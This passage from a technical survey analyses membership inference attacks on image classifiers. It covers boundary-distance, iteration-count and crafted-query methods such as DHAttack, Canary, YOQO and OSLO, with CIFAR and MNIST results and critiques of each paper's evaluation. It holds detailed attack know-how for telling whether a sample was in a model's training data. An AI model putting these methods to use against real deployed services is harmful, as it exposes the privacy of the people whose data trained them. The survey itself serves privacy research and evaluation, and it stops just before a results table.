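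Their attack estimates L2 distances with HopSkipJump, the label-only search described earlier, and uses a shadow model to choose τ. The next table gives its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. The CIFAR-100 model had 30,000 training images and the MNIST model had 1,000.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Confidence scores | 88.1% | 55.7% |
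| Boundary distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Boundary distance and shifted copies | 89.2% | 58.7% |

So labels alone were about as useful as scores. But the gap attack's 83.5% accuracy implies that the CIFAR-100 model was 67 points more accurate on its training data than on test data. Most of the distance attack's accuracy on this model comes from checking whether the label is right, and measuring the distance adds 4.5 points.

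On CIFAR-10, about 2,500 queries per sample were enough to match an attacker who has the model's weights and uses the Carlini–Wagner attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated the cost at about 25 cents per sample. With fewer than 300 queries, a cruder method did better. It counts how often the model correctly labels copies of the sample with random noise added, which happens less often near the boundary.

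Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, chose τ without a shadow model. They generated 100 images of random pixels, which are certainly non-members, and measured each image's distance to the decision boundary. Any τ between roughly the 30th and 80th percentiles of these distances worked well.

The attack experiments covered six CIFAR-10 networks with training sets of different sizes. On the most overfitted network, the average L2 distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The AUC stopped improving after about 2,500 queries per sample, but even 131 queries gave an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100. After 131 queries, the search is still far from the nearest boundary, but the point it has found is usually farther from the original sample for members than for non-members.

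Li and Zhang also measured each perturbation in four norms. On one CIFAR-10 network, the AUC was about 0.90 under L1, L2 and L∞, and 0.74 under L0. The choice among the first three hardly mattered, but Li and Zhang did not search for the nearest boundary in each norm. L0 probably does worse because HopSkipJump changes almost every pixel in every sample.

Adversarial examples might just be harder to find for members, which would inflate members' measured distances. To check this, Li and Zhang estimated certified radii, which they use as lower bounds on the distance to the boundary. The average radius was larger for members than for non-members in 23 of 24 combinations of network and dataset. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1036 against 0.1032, but on the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network the average was 0.18 for members and 0.09 for non-members.

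An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients instead. Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*, ran Auto-PGD on four public CIFAR-100 networks and used the size of the perturbation as the membership score. This score gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for the loss. They set no limit on the perturbation beyond the pixel range, because it did not need to be subtle.

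They stress that they measure the distance to an input that the model mislabels with high confidence, which is farther away than the decision boundary. Auto-PGD also maximises the loss rather than minimising the distance, so the measured distance depends partly on how far the search happened to move.

At the cut-off with the best accuracy, the attack wrongly flagged 20% to 33% of non-members. On the ResNeXt network, it flagged almost 99% of members but also 20.4% of non-members. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about one in 21 flagged samples would be a member.

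### Missed boundaries and mislabelled samples

HopSkipJump often ends at the boundary with the class of its starting image, even when a third class is closer. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) ran it ten times on each of 200 correctly labelled images. The distance was unstable, with a standard deviation of at least a tenth of the average, for 64 images on CIFAR-10 and 118 on CIFAR-100. Among the 93 CIFAR-10 images whose ten searches all ended in the same class, only one was unstable.

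Xu then started one search from each of the other classes and dropped the searches whose distance shrank slowly. This version came within 10% of the shortest known distance for 199 of 200 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary search did not get that close for 93 of the images (46.5%), which the paper's abstract reports as "more than half".

These large errors seem to explain little of the attack's weakness. With the better distances, the AUC rose only from 0.629 to 0.638 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.681 on CIFAR-100.

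Xu raises a second problem, which is that the evaluation includes samples the model mislabels. Nearly all of these are non-members, and the attack correctly identifies them as such without any search. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the AUC was 0.822 on an ordinary mix of samples and 0.727 on a mix without mislabelled ones. The lower figure is a fairer measure of what boundary distance contributes.

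### Easy non-members

Non-members that are easy to classify cause false alarms in attacks based on distance, just as they do in attacks based on loss. A clear photograph of a ship that resembles many ships in the training set will be far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on it. In the invented example, the test image at 24/255 is farther from the boundary than every training image. An attacker who wants no false alarms must therefore set τ to at least 24/255, and at that threshold the attack identifies no members.

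Real models behave much the same way. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li et al., USENIX Security 2025) reran the earlier attacks on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The boundary attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues had an AUC of 0.725, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was only 0.19%, compared with 0.1% for flagging samples at random.

Per-sample calibration addresses this, as it does for scores in LiRA. Xu's version compares a sample's distance to the boundary with the average distance for copies of it shifted by one pixel. The copies were not in the training data, so their average estimates what the sample's distance would be if it were a non-member. If a non-member is easy to classify, its shifted copies are too, so the difference is small. The table gives Xu's results on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images.

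| Membership score | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, ordinary search | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.629 |
| Distance, improved search | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.638 |
| Difference from neighbours, ordinary search | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.665 |
| Difference from neighbours, improved search | 1.4% | 4.0% | 0.715 |

Calibration helped more than better distances did, and the two together helped most. The figures at 0.1% FPR are fragile. With about 500 non-members, that rate allows no false positives, and 1.4% of the members is about seven images. The neighbours are also a doubtful substitute if the network was trained on randomly shifted copies of its images, as many are, because it has then in effect seen the neighbours too.

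Calibrating an attack against a reference model also changes which members are easiest to find. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that calibration weakens the signal on samples that are easy for both models. It hypothesises that the remaining signal is strongest near the boundary, where an uncalibrated attack would label samples "non-member".

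### DHAttack: walking to a white image

DHAttack, the attack that Li and colleagues propose, calibrates each sample with shadow models and does not look for the nearest boundary. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker collects images similar to the target's training data, 20,000 in the main experiments, and asks the target model to label them.
2. The attacker trains 256 shadow models on these images and labels. None of them trains on the samples under investigation, so all are OUT models.
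3. For each sample, the attacker walks in a straight line towards an entirely white image, usually in 30 equal steps, and counts the steps until the label changes. The attacker does this on the target and on every shadow model.
4. The attacker fits a bell curve to the 256 shadow counts and computes what share of the curve lies below the target's count. A high share suggests a member.

The linear example shows why a walk in an arbitrary direction can work. The model trained on (1, 1) had the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and a model not trained on it might have had 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. Here, (0, 0) stands for the white image. On the line from (1, 1) to (0, 0), the first model's score falls from 5 to −2 and crosses zero 71% of the way along. The second model's score falls from 2 to −5 and crosses zero 29% of the way along. With 30 steps, the label changes at step 22 on the first model and at step 9 on the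 second. The shortest distances to the boundary were 1 and 0.4, so the distance along the line and the shortest distance are both 2.5 times as large for the model trained on the point.

Suppose the shadow models' counts for this sample average 9, with a standard deviation of 4. The target's count of 22 lies above more than 99.9% of the bell curve, so the sample looks like a member. For an easy non-member, the shadow counts might average 25 and the target's count might also be 25, which lies above only 50% of the curve. Because the non-member has the higher raw count, a single cut-off on raw counts could not flag the first sample without also flagging the second.

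Li and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 10,000 as non-members. The table gives the best result of each attack. TrajectoryMIA combines the boundary distance with losses recorded while the attacker trains a copy of the target.

| Attack | VGG-16: TPR at 0.1% FPR | VGG-16: AUC | ResNet-56: TPR at 0.1% FPR | ResNet-56: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
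| Li and Zhang | 0.19% | 0.726 | 0.17% | 0.605 |
| Choquette-Choo and colleagues | 0.19% | 0.725 | 0.17% | 0.694 |
| TrajectoryMIA | 0.34% | 0.730 | 0.14% | 0.615 |
| DHAttack | 1.56% | 0.719 | 2.58% | 0.752 |

On ResNet-56, DHAttack identified about 258 of the 10,000 members while wrongly flagging ten non-members, using 50 queries per sample. The older boundary attacks identified about 17 with the same number of false alarms, using between 700 and 11,000 queries per sample. On an equal mix of members and non-members, 96% of the samples DHAttack flags would be members, compared with 63% for the older attacks. No other label-only attack in the comparison, including YOQO, which sends a single crafted query, identified as many as 0.2% of the members on this network.

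The samples DHAttack ranks highest are much more likely to be members than those the older attacks rank highest. It is not better at ranking samples in general, since three of the older attacks have a slightly higher AUC on VGG-16.

The baselines may be less reliable than they appear in the table. According to Li and colleagues, the two older boundary attacks differ only in how they choose τ, and the AUC doesn't depend on τ, so the two attacks should have similar AUCs. But on a third network, MobileNetV2, the AUCs are 0.561 and 0.702, with similar numbers of queries. The gap at low FPR is large enough that this discrepancy probably doesn't change the conclusion.

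All these networks were badly overfitted. ResNet-56, for example, classified 98.7% of its training images correctly but only 66.2% of test images. Li and colleagues also trained two networks on photographs of traffic signs, and the gaps between training and test accuracy were only 8 and 7 points. The TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.68% on the first network and 0.16% on the second. The best older attack had a TPR of 0.12% on the second.

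The count of 50 queries also excludes the 20,000 used to label the attacker's images. This adds few queries per sample when the attacker tests thousands of samples, but an attacker interested in one person's record would need all 20,000 for that record. The labeling step is optional, however, and skipping it lowered the TPR on VGG-16 only from 1.56% to 1.38%.

### Does the gain come from calibration or from the direction?

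DHAttack uses a fixed direction and also calibrates with shadow models, so its success alone does not show that a fixed direction is better than the shortest path. One experiment keeps the walk to white but replaces the 256 shadow models with one, and subtracts that model's count from the target's. On VGG-16, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 1.56% to 0.32%. This removed about nine tenths of the gain over the older boundary attacks, even though one shadow model still provides some calibration. Adding shadow models improved the results only up to about 128.

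A second experiment keeps the calibration and changes what happens at each step. The figures are TPRs at 0.1% FPR.

| Change at each step | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards white | 1.56% | 2.58% | 2.93% |
| Towards black | 1.22% | 2.53% | 4.04% |
| More blurring | 1.69% | 0.90% | 3.30% |
| More rotation | 0.87% | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| More shrinking | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.30% |

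Small differences mean little, because the paper reports both 2.93% and 4.00% for walks to white on MobileNetV2 in different experiments. But the direction clearly matters, since walking to white or black and blurring the image mostly work, while shrinking the image is no better than guessing on two of the three networks.

Li and colleagues also tried moving samples towards other photographs. Traffic signs made better end points than CIFAR-10 images. A CIFAR-10 image may belong to the same class as the sample, in which case the predicted label might never change along the way. When the end point is a white image, almost every sample changes label before it turns white.

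The main benefit of a fixed direction is that it needs fewer queries. Li and colleagues tracked individual samples on VGG-16, with distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After 100 queries, HopSkipJump estimated a distance of 0.62 for one member and 0.65 for one non-member, although members are expected to be farther from the boundary. After 2,000 queries, its estimates were 0.48 for the member and 0.10 for the non-member. The walk to white, which uses a fixed direction, gave 0.80 for the member and 0.30 for the non-member after 10 queries, and 0.72 and 0.26 after 50.

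DHAttack could find the crossing with fewer queries by repeatedly halving the line, as HopSkipJump does. Li and colleagues decided against this because the label can change back and forth along the line, so halving may find a later crossing. Very fine steps are also a problem because they pick up more of these brief changes. Li and colleagues recommend between 10 and 50 steps.

A shorter walk would not help the attacker, but this one goes far beyond the usual perturbation limits. For a CIFAR image that is mid-grey throughout, one of the thirty steps changes every value by about 4/255. That is an L2 distance of 0.92, already above the usual limit of 0.5. The member in the example kept its label for 72% of the way to white, which for the grey image would be an L2 distance of about 20, forty times the limit. An image that pale may no longer have a clear correct label, so the label change at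 the end of the walk may not be a mistake, and the result may not be an adversarial example.

To infer membership, an attacker needs distances that are comparable between the target and shadow models, but does not have to search near the sample. Measuring along the same fixed line on every model makes the distances comparable. HopSkipJump can end at a different class on each model, so its distances can differ partly for reasons unrelated to membership.

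This does not prove that the shortest distance is a worse signal, because Li and colleagues never calibrate it with their 256 shadow models. That experiment would settle the question. The closest evidence is in Xu's table, where a calibrated shortest distance identified some members at a low false positive rate once the search was reliable. An attacker who can make many queries might do as well with the shortest distance as with a walk to white, or better.

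Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that finding the smallest perturbation and separating members from non-members are different tasks. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack but aimed for a mixture of labels instead of a single one, which changes the search direction. The best of the 16 settings they tried raised membership inference accuracy from 52.0% to 58.2% on CIFAR-100, but none improved on the ordinary search's 57.6% on CIFAR-10. The best setting also differed between datasets, so an attacker would first have to find it.

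Some services explain their predictions, which saves the attacker the search. One kind of explanation is a similar input that gets a different label, and the attacker only has to measure its distance from the original sample. Another, called LIME, approximates the model near the sample with a linear formula, from which the attacker can compute a distance to the boundary. The XposedMIA attack of Hamdache and colleagues uses such explanations and needs one query per sample, plus 30 to 100 samples of known membership to set the cut-off. It still applies one cut-off to all samples, so it can still mistake easy non-members for members.

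### Counting iterations instead of distance

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a different membership score in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*. Their attack, IMIA, counts the iterations an adversarial search needs to succeed on the sample. A count above a cut-off suggests that the sample was in the training data. The attack needs no shadow models. Its search method is PGD if the attacker has the weights, SimBA if the attacker sees scores, and HopSkipJump if the attacker sees only labels.

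They present the count as a new signal that separates members from non-members where distance does not. Whether the count is a new signal depends on how the search moves, and SimBA is the easiest case to analyse. SimBA works through a fixed list of directions, all at right angles to each other. It tries one direction at a time, adding or subtracting a step of length α, and keeps the step if the probability of the correct label falls.

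By Pythagoras' theorem, T accepted steps in different directions produce a perturbation of L2 length α√T, or less if some pixels reach black or white. With α = 0.2, 25 steps give a length of at most 1, and 100 steps at most 2. Apart from the effect of the pixel range, the number of accepted steps and the length of the perturbation therefore rank the samples in the same order, so a cut-off on either has the same AUC.

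If the step count includes rejected steps, it can also reflect how hard it was to lower the probability. Two samples might each need 100 accepted steps, but one might need another 200 attempts because most directions did not lower the probability. Xue and colleagues do not say whether they count rejected steps.

PGD likewise needs many steps when a sample's L∞ distance to the decision boundary is large, because T steps of size α can move each pixel by at most αT. The search may also move back and forth, in which case it takes more steps than the distance requires.

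The meaning of the count is less clear for HopSkipJump. This search starts from an image that already has a different label, so it has an adversarial example before the first iteration. The count must therefore run until the example meets some further requirement, which Xue and colleagues do not specify. The natural choice would be a distance limit. The count would then measure how quickly the search gets within that limit, and the search would never succeed for a sample whose true distance to the boundary exceeds it.

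When only labels are available, the iteration count seems to act as another unit for distance. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, its AUC ranged from 0.7 points below to 2.8 points above that of the boundary distance, on a 100-point scale, and was 0.6 points higher on average.

In the white-box results on CIFAR-100, counting PGD iterations beat the boundary distance by 3 to 8 points of AUC. The difference was largest on ResNet, where the iteration count reached 96.1 and the distance 88.4. On CIFAR-10 the two were within about a point of each other. The count may do better because a network is so confident about many of its training images that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, and the search makes little progress at first. The count would then reflect both distance and confidence.

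Xue and colleagues support their case against distance with two plots of a ResNet, but the plots use different datasets. The first shows that distance fails to separate members from non-members on CIFAR-10. The second shows that the iteration count does separate them on CIFAR-100, where every attack on their ResNet does better. A more convincing test would check whether members and non-members at the same boundary distance still differ in iteration count.

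IMIA also uses one cut-off for all samples, so an easy non-member that takes many iterations will look like a member. Xue and colleagues don't report TPR at a low FPR, so we can't tell whether the iteration count is any better than distance at identifying members with few false alarms.

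## How far from the sample may a crafted membership query move?

In the boundary attacks of the previous section, the attacker moves a sample and watches how the target model labels it. An attacker with shadow models can do most of this work in advance by searching near the sample for a point where the outputs of IN models and OUT models differ. The attacker then sends only that point to the target.

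The linear example shows how far such a query should move. The IN model, trained on (1, 1), had the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and an OUT model, trained without it, might have had 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. If a query moves an L2 distance r from (1, 1) in the direction that lowers the score fastest, its score is 5 − 5r on the IN model and 2 − 5r on the OUT model.

| Distance r | Query | Score on the IN model | Score on the OUT model |
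|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.82, 0.76) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | (0.58, 0.44) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.2 | (0.28, 0.04) | −1 | −4 |

At r = 0.3 both models label the query positive, and at r = 1.2 both label it negative. The labels differ only when r is between 0.4 and 1, which are the sample's boundary distances on the two models. An attacker who sees only labels can learn from one query whether the target trained on the sample, but only if r is in that range.

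An attacker who sees scores would not need to move the query here, because the two scores differ by 3 at every distance. In a deep network the difference varies from point to point, so moving the query can help that attacker too.

### Canary: queries that overfit

The Canary attack (Wen et al., 2022; ICLR 2023) is for attackers who can see the target model's scores. It applies LiRA's test to a crafted input instead of the original sample. The test compares the target model's confidence with bell curves fitted to the confidences of the IN and OUT models.

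Let p be a model's confidence in the sample's correct label y at the perturbed input x + δ. Canary looks for the δ that solves

minimise (average of −log p over the IN models) + (average of −log(1 − p) over the OUT models), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term is small when the IN models are confident in y, and the second is small when the OUT models are not confident in y. The paper's introduction to this formula describes the reverse, with high losses on the IN models and low losses on the OUT models. The formula is the more natural choice, since the IN models have learned to give x the label y.

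The search starts at x, sometimes with a little noise added, and takes 40 steps. At each step it draws two IN and two OUT models at random, computes the gradient of the objective and updates δ. It then projects δ onto the L∞ ball and the pixel range. The attacker crafts ten such queries for each sample and averages the results of the ten tests.

Wen and colleagues explain the need for a limit by comparing the search to ordinary training, with the query's pixel values as the weights and the shadow models as the training examples. A CIFAR-10 query has 3,072 adjustable numbers, but the attacker has only 64 shadow models to fit them to.

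If the shadow models were linear, an attacker could choose the score each one gives to the query by solving 64 equations in 3,072 unknowns. If pixel values were also unbounded, this system would have infinitely many solutions unless the models' weight vectors were linearly dependent. The attacker could shuffle the IN and OUT labels at random and still find a query that separates the two groups perfectly. Perfect separation of the shadow models is therefore not evidence that a query will work on the target.

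The same thing happened with real networks. When Wen and colleagues searched without a limit, they easily found queries that separated all the shadow models used in the search. The same queries produced random confidences on held-out shadow models.

A two-coordinate example shows why staying close helps. Suppose the attacker's only shadow models are the two in the table above. The distant query (5.3, −3) separates them, with scores of 1.9 and −1.1. Now suppose the target was trained on different data and weights the coordinates the other way round. Its score is 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 if it trained on the sample and 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5 if it did not. At (1, 1) these scores are 5 and 2, the same as for the shadow models. At the distant query they are 10.2 and 7.2, so the label is positive either way. At the nearby query (0.58, 0.44) they are 1.64 and −1.36, so the label still reveals membership.

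Models that behave alike at the sample x can behave very differently far from it. Wen and colleagues express the same idea in terms of the loss, hoping that a query near x stays in the same valley as x instead of falling into an arbitrary minimum elsewhere.

Their measurements fit this explanation. As they raised ε, the fit to the shadow models kept improving. Success on the target was slightly higher at ε = 2 than at ε = 1, but it fell quickly above 2. They used ε = 2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ε = 6 for MNIST.

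The paper does not give a unit for ε, so these values cannot be compared directly with limits such as 8/255. The unit cannot be the full pixel range, because a limit of 1 would then allow any image, so raising ε above 2 would change nothing.

The next table gives the TPR at 1% FPR. In the online setting, the attacker has both IN and OUT models. In the offline setting, the attacker has only OUT models, and Canary drops the IN term from its objective.

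| Dataset | LiRA, online | Canary, online | LiRA, offline | Canary, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.84% | 21.98% | 9.85% | 12.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.92% | 56.83% | 42.02% | 44.78% |
| MNIST | 3.95% | 5.23% | 2.66% | 3.06% |

Random noise within the same limit gave 17.87% on CIFAR-10 in the online setting, almost the same as LiRA on the original image. The gain therefore comes from the search, not from moving away from the sample. The gain is modest. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, the share of flagged samples that are members would rise from 15% to 18%.

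Wen and colleagues also tried six versions of the objective, and all six separated the shadow models perfectly. On the target, the TPR at 1% FPR ranged from 19.85% to 21.98% online and from 8.04% to 12.60% offline, where four of the six did worse than plain LiRA. The best version, used in the table above, replaces the two logarithms with the network's raw score for y. An attacker could not have picked it by comparing how well the versions fit the shadow models.

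Drawing only two IN and two OUT models at each step also helps prevent overfitting, and raised the TPR by about two points compared with drawing 32 of each. A third influence is how similar the boundaries of separately trained networks are. In the online setting, Canary gained 4.1 and 2.3 points on the two architectures whose boundaries earlier work had found most reproducible, and about half a point on the other two.

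Canary takes about 2.4 seconds per sample for ten queries, compared with 0.6 seconds for LiRA, not counting the time to train the shadow models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites a test in which LiRA did little better than guessing with two shadow models. Canary uses the same decision rule, so it probably wouldn't do well with so few models either. The papers on OSLO and LeakBoost, two later attacks described below, cite Canary but don't compare against it, so most of the evidence for its advantage comes from the experiments in its own paper.

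### AMIA: a similar peak at a small limit

*Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations* (Ali, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) describes AMIA, an attack closely related to Canary. AMIA also searches for a perturbation that makes IN models more confident than OUT models, keeps each coordinate of the perturbation between −ε and ε, and applies LiRA's test to the perturbed sample.

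AMIA needs fewer shadow models because it handles many samples together. The attacker randomly splits 200 candidate samples into two halves, trains one model on each half plus some other data, and repeats this 50 times. The resulting 100 models include 50 IN models and 50 OUT models for every candidate.

Ali and colleagues tried several values of ε on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On all three, success rose from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.02 and then declined. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.02 is about 5/255. They attribute the decline to large perturbations capturing the loss around the sample less well. Overfitting to the shadow models would produce the same peak, but they do not report how the fit changed with ε.

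At 1% FPR, AMIA identified 6% of members on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0% for offline LiRA. On MNIST the figures were 6% and 2%. On CIFAR-10 offline LiRA was slightly better at that rate, and it was clearly better in most of the tests with fewer shadow models. With 200 candidates, about half of them non-members, a 1% FPR means one false alarm, and 6% of members is about six images.

The comparison with offline LiRA doesn't isolate the benefit of the perturbation, because AMIA also uses IN models and offline LiRA does not. Ali and colleagues left out online LiRA because, they said, it would have needed 10,000 shadow models, but that figure assumes training new models for every candidate. Wen and colleagues ran online LiRA with a shared pool of 64 models, each trained on a random half of the data. Ali and colleagues could have isolated the perturbation's effect without training more models,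 by setting ε to zero and running the same test on their 100 models.

In the Canary experiments on MNIST, adding IN models raised LiRA's TPR from 2.66% to 3.95%, and crafting the query raised it further to 5.23%. These figures suggest that the two steps might deserve about equal credit, since each added about 1.3 percentage points.

### YOQO: one query and one label

An attacker who sees only labels learns much less from a query, so the query has to be an input that gets the sample's label from models trained on the sample and another label from models trained without it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Query Once*, call the set of such inputs the improvement area. In the linear example, it is the strip between the two boundaries, where 3x₁ + 4x₂ is between 2 and 5. For a deep network the area is small, because one more training sample barely moves the boundary.

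The YOQO attack crafts one query and sends it to the target model. If the model gives the query the sample's correct label, the attacker concludes that the sample is a member.

In the online version, the attacker trains 16 OUT models and 16 IN models. Each IN model uses the same training data as one of the OUT models, plus the sample. The search then adjusts the query to make the IN models likely to give it the correct label and each OUT model likely to give it the label that model ranked second for the original sample.

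Aiming for the second-ranked label has two advantages. It avoids a problem with the loss Wu and colleagues first considered, which made the correct label as unlikely as possible on the OUT models. That loss has no lower limit, so the search could keep reducing it while neglecting the IN models. Training on the sample is also most likely to have moved the boundary with the second-ranked class. Aiming for a random wrong label instead lowered accuracy from 81.65% to 75.15%.

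The online version has no explicit distance limit. The IN models limit the distance indirectly, because they no longer give a query its correct label once it moves too far from the sample.

### The penalty that replaces the IN models

Training IN models for every new sample is expensive, so the offline version of YOQO does without them. Nothing then marks the far edge of the improvement area, and a penalty on distance takes over:

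minimise (sum over the OUT models of −log q) + γ · (mean squared change per pixel value)

Here q is the probability that an OUT model gives its second-ranked label. Wu and colleagues set γ to 5. The idea is that a query closer to the sample is more likely to keep the sample's label on any model trained on that sample.

In the linear example, a large γ might hold the query at a distance of 0.3, where even the OUT model labels it positive, so the attack would flag the sample as a member whether or not it is one. With a suitable γ, the query stops between 0.4 and 1, and the attack answers correctly. With a very small γ, the query might move past 1, where the IN model also changes its label and the attack misses a member.

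Raising γ should therefore increase both the number of members found and the number of false alarms. Recall, the share of members that the attack finds (also called TPR), should rise. Precision, the share of flagged samples that are members, should fall once false alarms grow faster than correct detections. The curves that Wu and colleagues measured show both changes. They interpret the change as "more false negatives and fewer true positives", which cannot be right, because higher recall on the same samples means fewer false negatives and more true positives.

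In the extreme case of an enormous γ, the query is the sample itself, and YOQO becomes the gap attack.

As with any penalty, the same γ leads to different distances for different samples and models. The search stops when it reaches a threshold (8 in the offline version) or after 35 iterations. If the threshold applies to the total loss, the search ends when the 16 OUT models give their second-ranked label a typical probability of about 61%. That would put the query just past those models' decision boundaries, and the stopping rule might then control the distance as much as γ does.

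### How well one label works

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, using 250 members and 250 non-members. The table gives accuracies for four of the six architectures. The boundary attack used more than 20,000 queries per sample to measure L2 distances.

| Network | Gap attack | Boundary attack | YOQO online | YOQO offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 67.9% | 81.4% | 81.7% | 79.2% |
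| VGG16 | 62.7% | 63.8% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| ResNet18 | 72.7% | 83.9% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Inceptionv3 | 60.2% | 61.1% | 77.6% | 75.1% |

YOQO did about as well as the boundary attack on CNN7, worse on ResNet18, and much better on VGG16 and Inceptionv3. On the last two, the boundary attack barely improved on the gap attack. This may be partly because the boundary attack's cut-off, which came from shadow models, did not suit those networks. YOQO did almost as well without IN models on all four networks.

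In a more revealing test, Wu and colleagues used only the 10% of members and the 10% of non-members farthest from the boundary. The boundary attack was right on 53% to 54% of them, depending on the norm, because a large distance is weak evidence of membership when every sample has one. Online YOQO was right on 61% to 65%, and offline YOQO on 57% to 60%. A query crafted for the individual sample still provides some information about easy samples, though not much.

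Wu and colleagues do not report TPR at a low FPR, arguing that YOQO returns one label per sample and so has no threshold to adjust. But in their experiments, changing γ, or the corresponding weight in the online version, trades recall against precision. An attacker could therefore craft the queries several times with different weights and choose a setting with few enough false positives. YOQO's poor result in the DHAttack comparison gives reason to doubt that any setting would find many members at a very low FPR.

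*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) replaces IN models without moving the query. For each sample, the attacker uses the shadow models' confidences on other samples, called proxies, to estimate how IN models would behave. The attacker then queries the target with the original sample. This requires confidence scores, so it does not help an attacker who sees only labels.

### OSLO: a separate limit for each sample

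A distance that works for one sample may be useless for another. Suppose the improvement area is between 0.4 and 1 for an ordinary sample, between 0.1 and 0.3 for a hard one, and between 1.5 and 1.8 for an easy one. These ranges don't overlap, so no single distance works for all three. If an attacker moves each sample by 0.7, only the result for the ordinary sample is useful. The hard sample changes its label even if it is a member, and the easy sample keeps its label even if it is not a member.

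*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) uses shadow models to set the perturbation distance for each sample. None of these models is trained on the samples under investigation, so all are OUT models. The attacker divides them into source models, which supply the gradients, and validation models, which are used to determine when to stop. For CIFAR-10, the attack used three source models and nine validation models, with architectures different from the target's.

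The attack then goes through the following steps for each sample:

1. It sets an L∞ limit of 1/255 and uses the source models to search for an adversarial example within it.
2. After each step of the search, it checks how confident the validation models are in the correct label. If their confidence has fallen below a threshold τ, the search stops.
3. If the search has not stopped by the end of a stage, the limit grows by another 1/255, up to a maximum of 80/255.
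4. The attacker sends the final image to the target. If the target still gives the correct label, the attacker concludes that the sample is a member.

The reasoning is that the perturbation was large enough to fool models that were not trained on the sample, so if it does not fool the target, the target was probably trained on the sample.

To test how much this procedure helps, Peng and colleagues removed the validation models and used the same limit for every sample. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 target. Precision is calculated from the two rates, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

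| How the attack sets the distance | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 for every sample | 20.1% | 13% | 61% |
| 16/255 for every sample | 2.3% | 1.4% | 62% |
| 32/255 for every sample | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Separate limits, stop when the label changes | 61.0% | 30.8% | 66% |
| Separate limits, τ = 0.1 | 13.1% | 3.0% | 81% |
| Separate limits, τ = 0.01 | 7.8% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Separate limits, τ = 0.001 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 96% |

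Doubling a uniform limit from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the numbers of flagged members and non-members in almost the same proportion, so precision stayed near 60%. At 32/255, nearly every image fooled the target, and the attack flagged only about one in a thousand members and one in a thousand non-members. With separate limits, lowering τ reduced the number of flagged non-members much faster than that of members. The attack reached 96.2% precision at 5% recall, flagging about 50 members and two non-members.

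Even with separate limits, 30.8% of non-members kept their correct label on the target when the search stopped as soon as the label changed on the validation models. As in other transfer attacks, an example that barely crosses one model's boundary often fails to cross another's. Lowering τ adds a safety margin by pushing the query further past the validation models' boundaries.

The margin lowers recall. At τ = 0.001, the target mislabelled the query for 95% of members. Training on these samples had not moved the target's boundary far enough for the query to keep its correct label. The attack works well on the few members that moved the boundary a lot during training.

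If one in a hundred candidates is a member, only about one in five samples flagged at τ = 0.001 is a member. With the uniform limit of 8/255, about one in 65 flagged samples would be a member.

On CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 18.9% of members at 1% FPR, while none of the earlier label-only attacks in the comparison exceeded 2.7%. At 0.1% FPR, OSLO identified 6.7% and the best earlier attack 0.3%. The test included 1,000 non-members, so 0.1% FPR allows only one false alarm.

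The details of the search seem to matter little. Peng and colleagues tried six ways of making adversarial examples that transfer between models and found no significant differences. The attack also kept its precision above 95% when the target and shadow models used different training algorithms. Sending several queries per sample, each crafted with a different τ, helped little because the query with the lowest τ determined the result in nearly every case.

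In practice, an attacker needs some known non-members to choose τ. To get an FPR of 5%, they can lower τ until the crafted queries fool the target on 95% of these non-members.

Peng and colleagues left YOQO out of their experiments because its balance of TPR and FPR "cannot" be adjusted. This reason is weak, since OSLO also gets a single label for each sample and still obtains a curve of results by crafting the queries again with different values of τ. Varying YOQO's weights could serve the same purpose, so the two attacks could have been compared.

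### LeakBoost: no distance limit

An attacker who has the target's weights can craft a query without shadow models. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack that works directly on the target and does not limit the query's distance from the sample.

The attack starts from an image of random noise and changes it to make the network's internal activations resemble those the sample produces. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker runs an existing membership test on the resulting image. The most successful test was GLiR, which examines how the loss on an image responds to changes in the model's weights.

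The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for this combination and for the best of four other attacks that use the weights.

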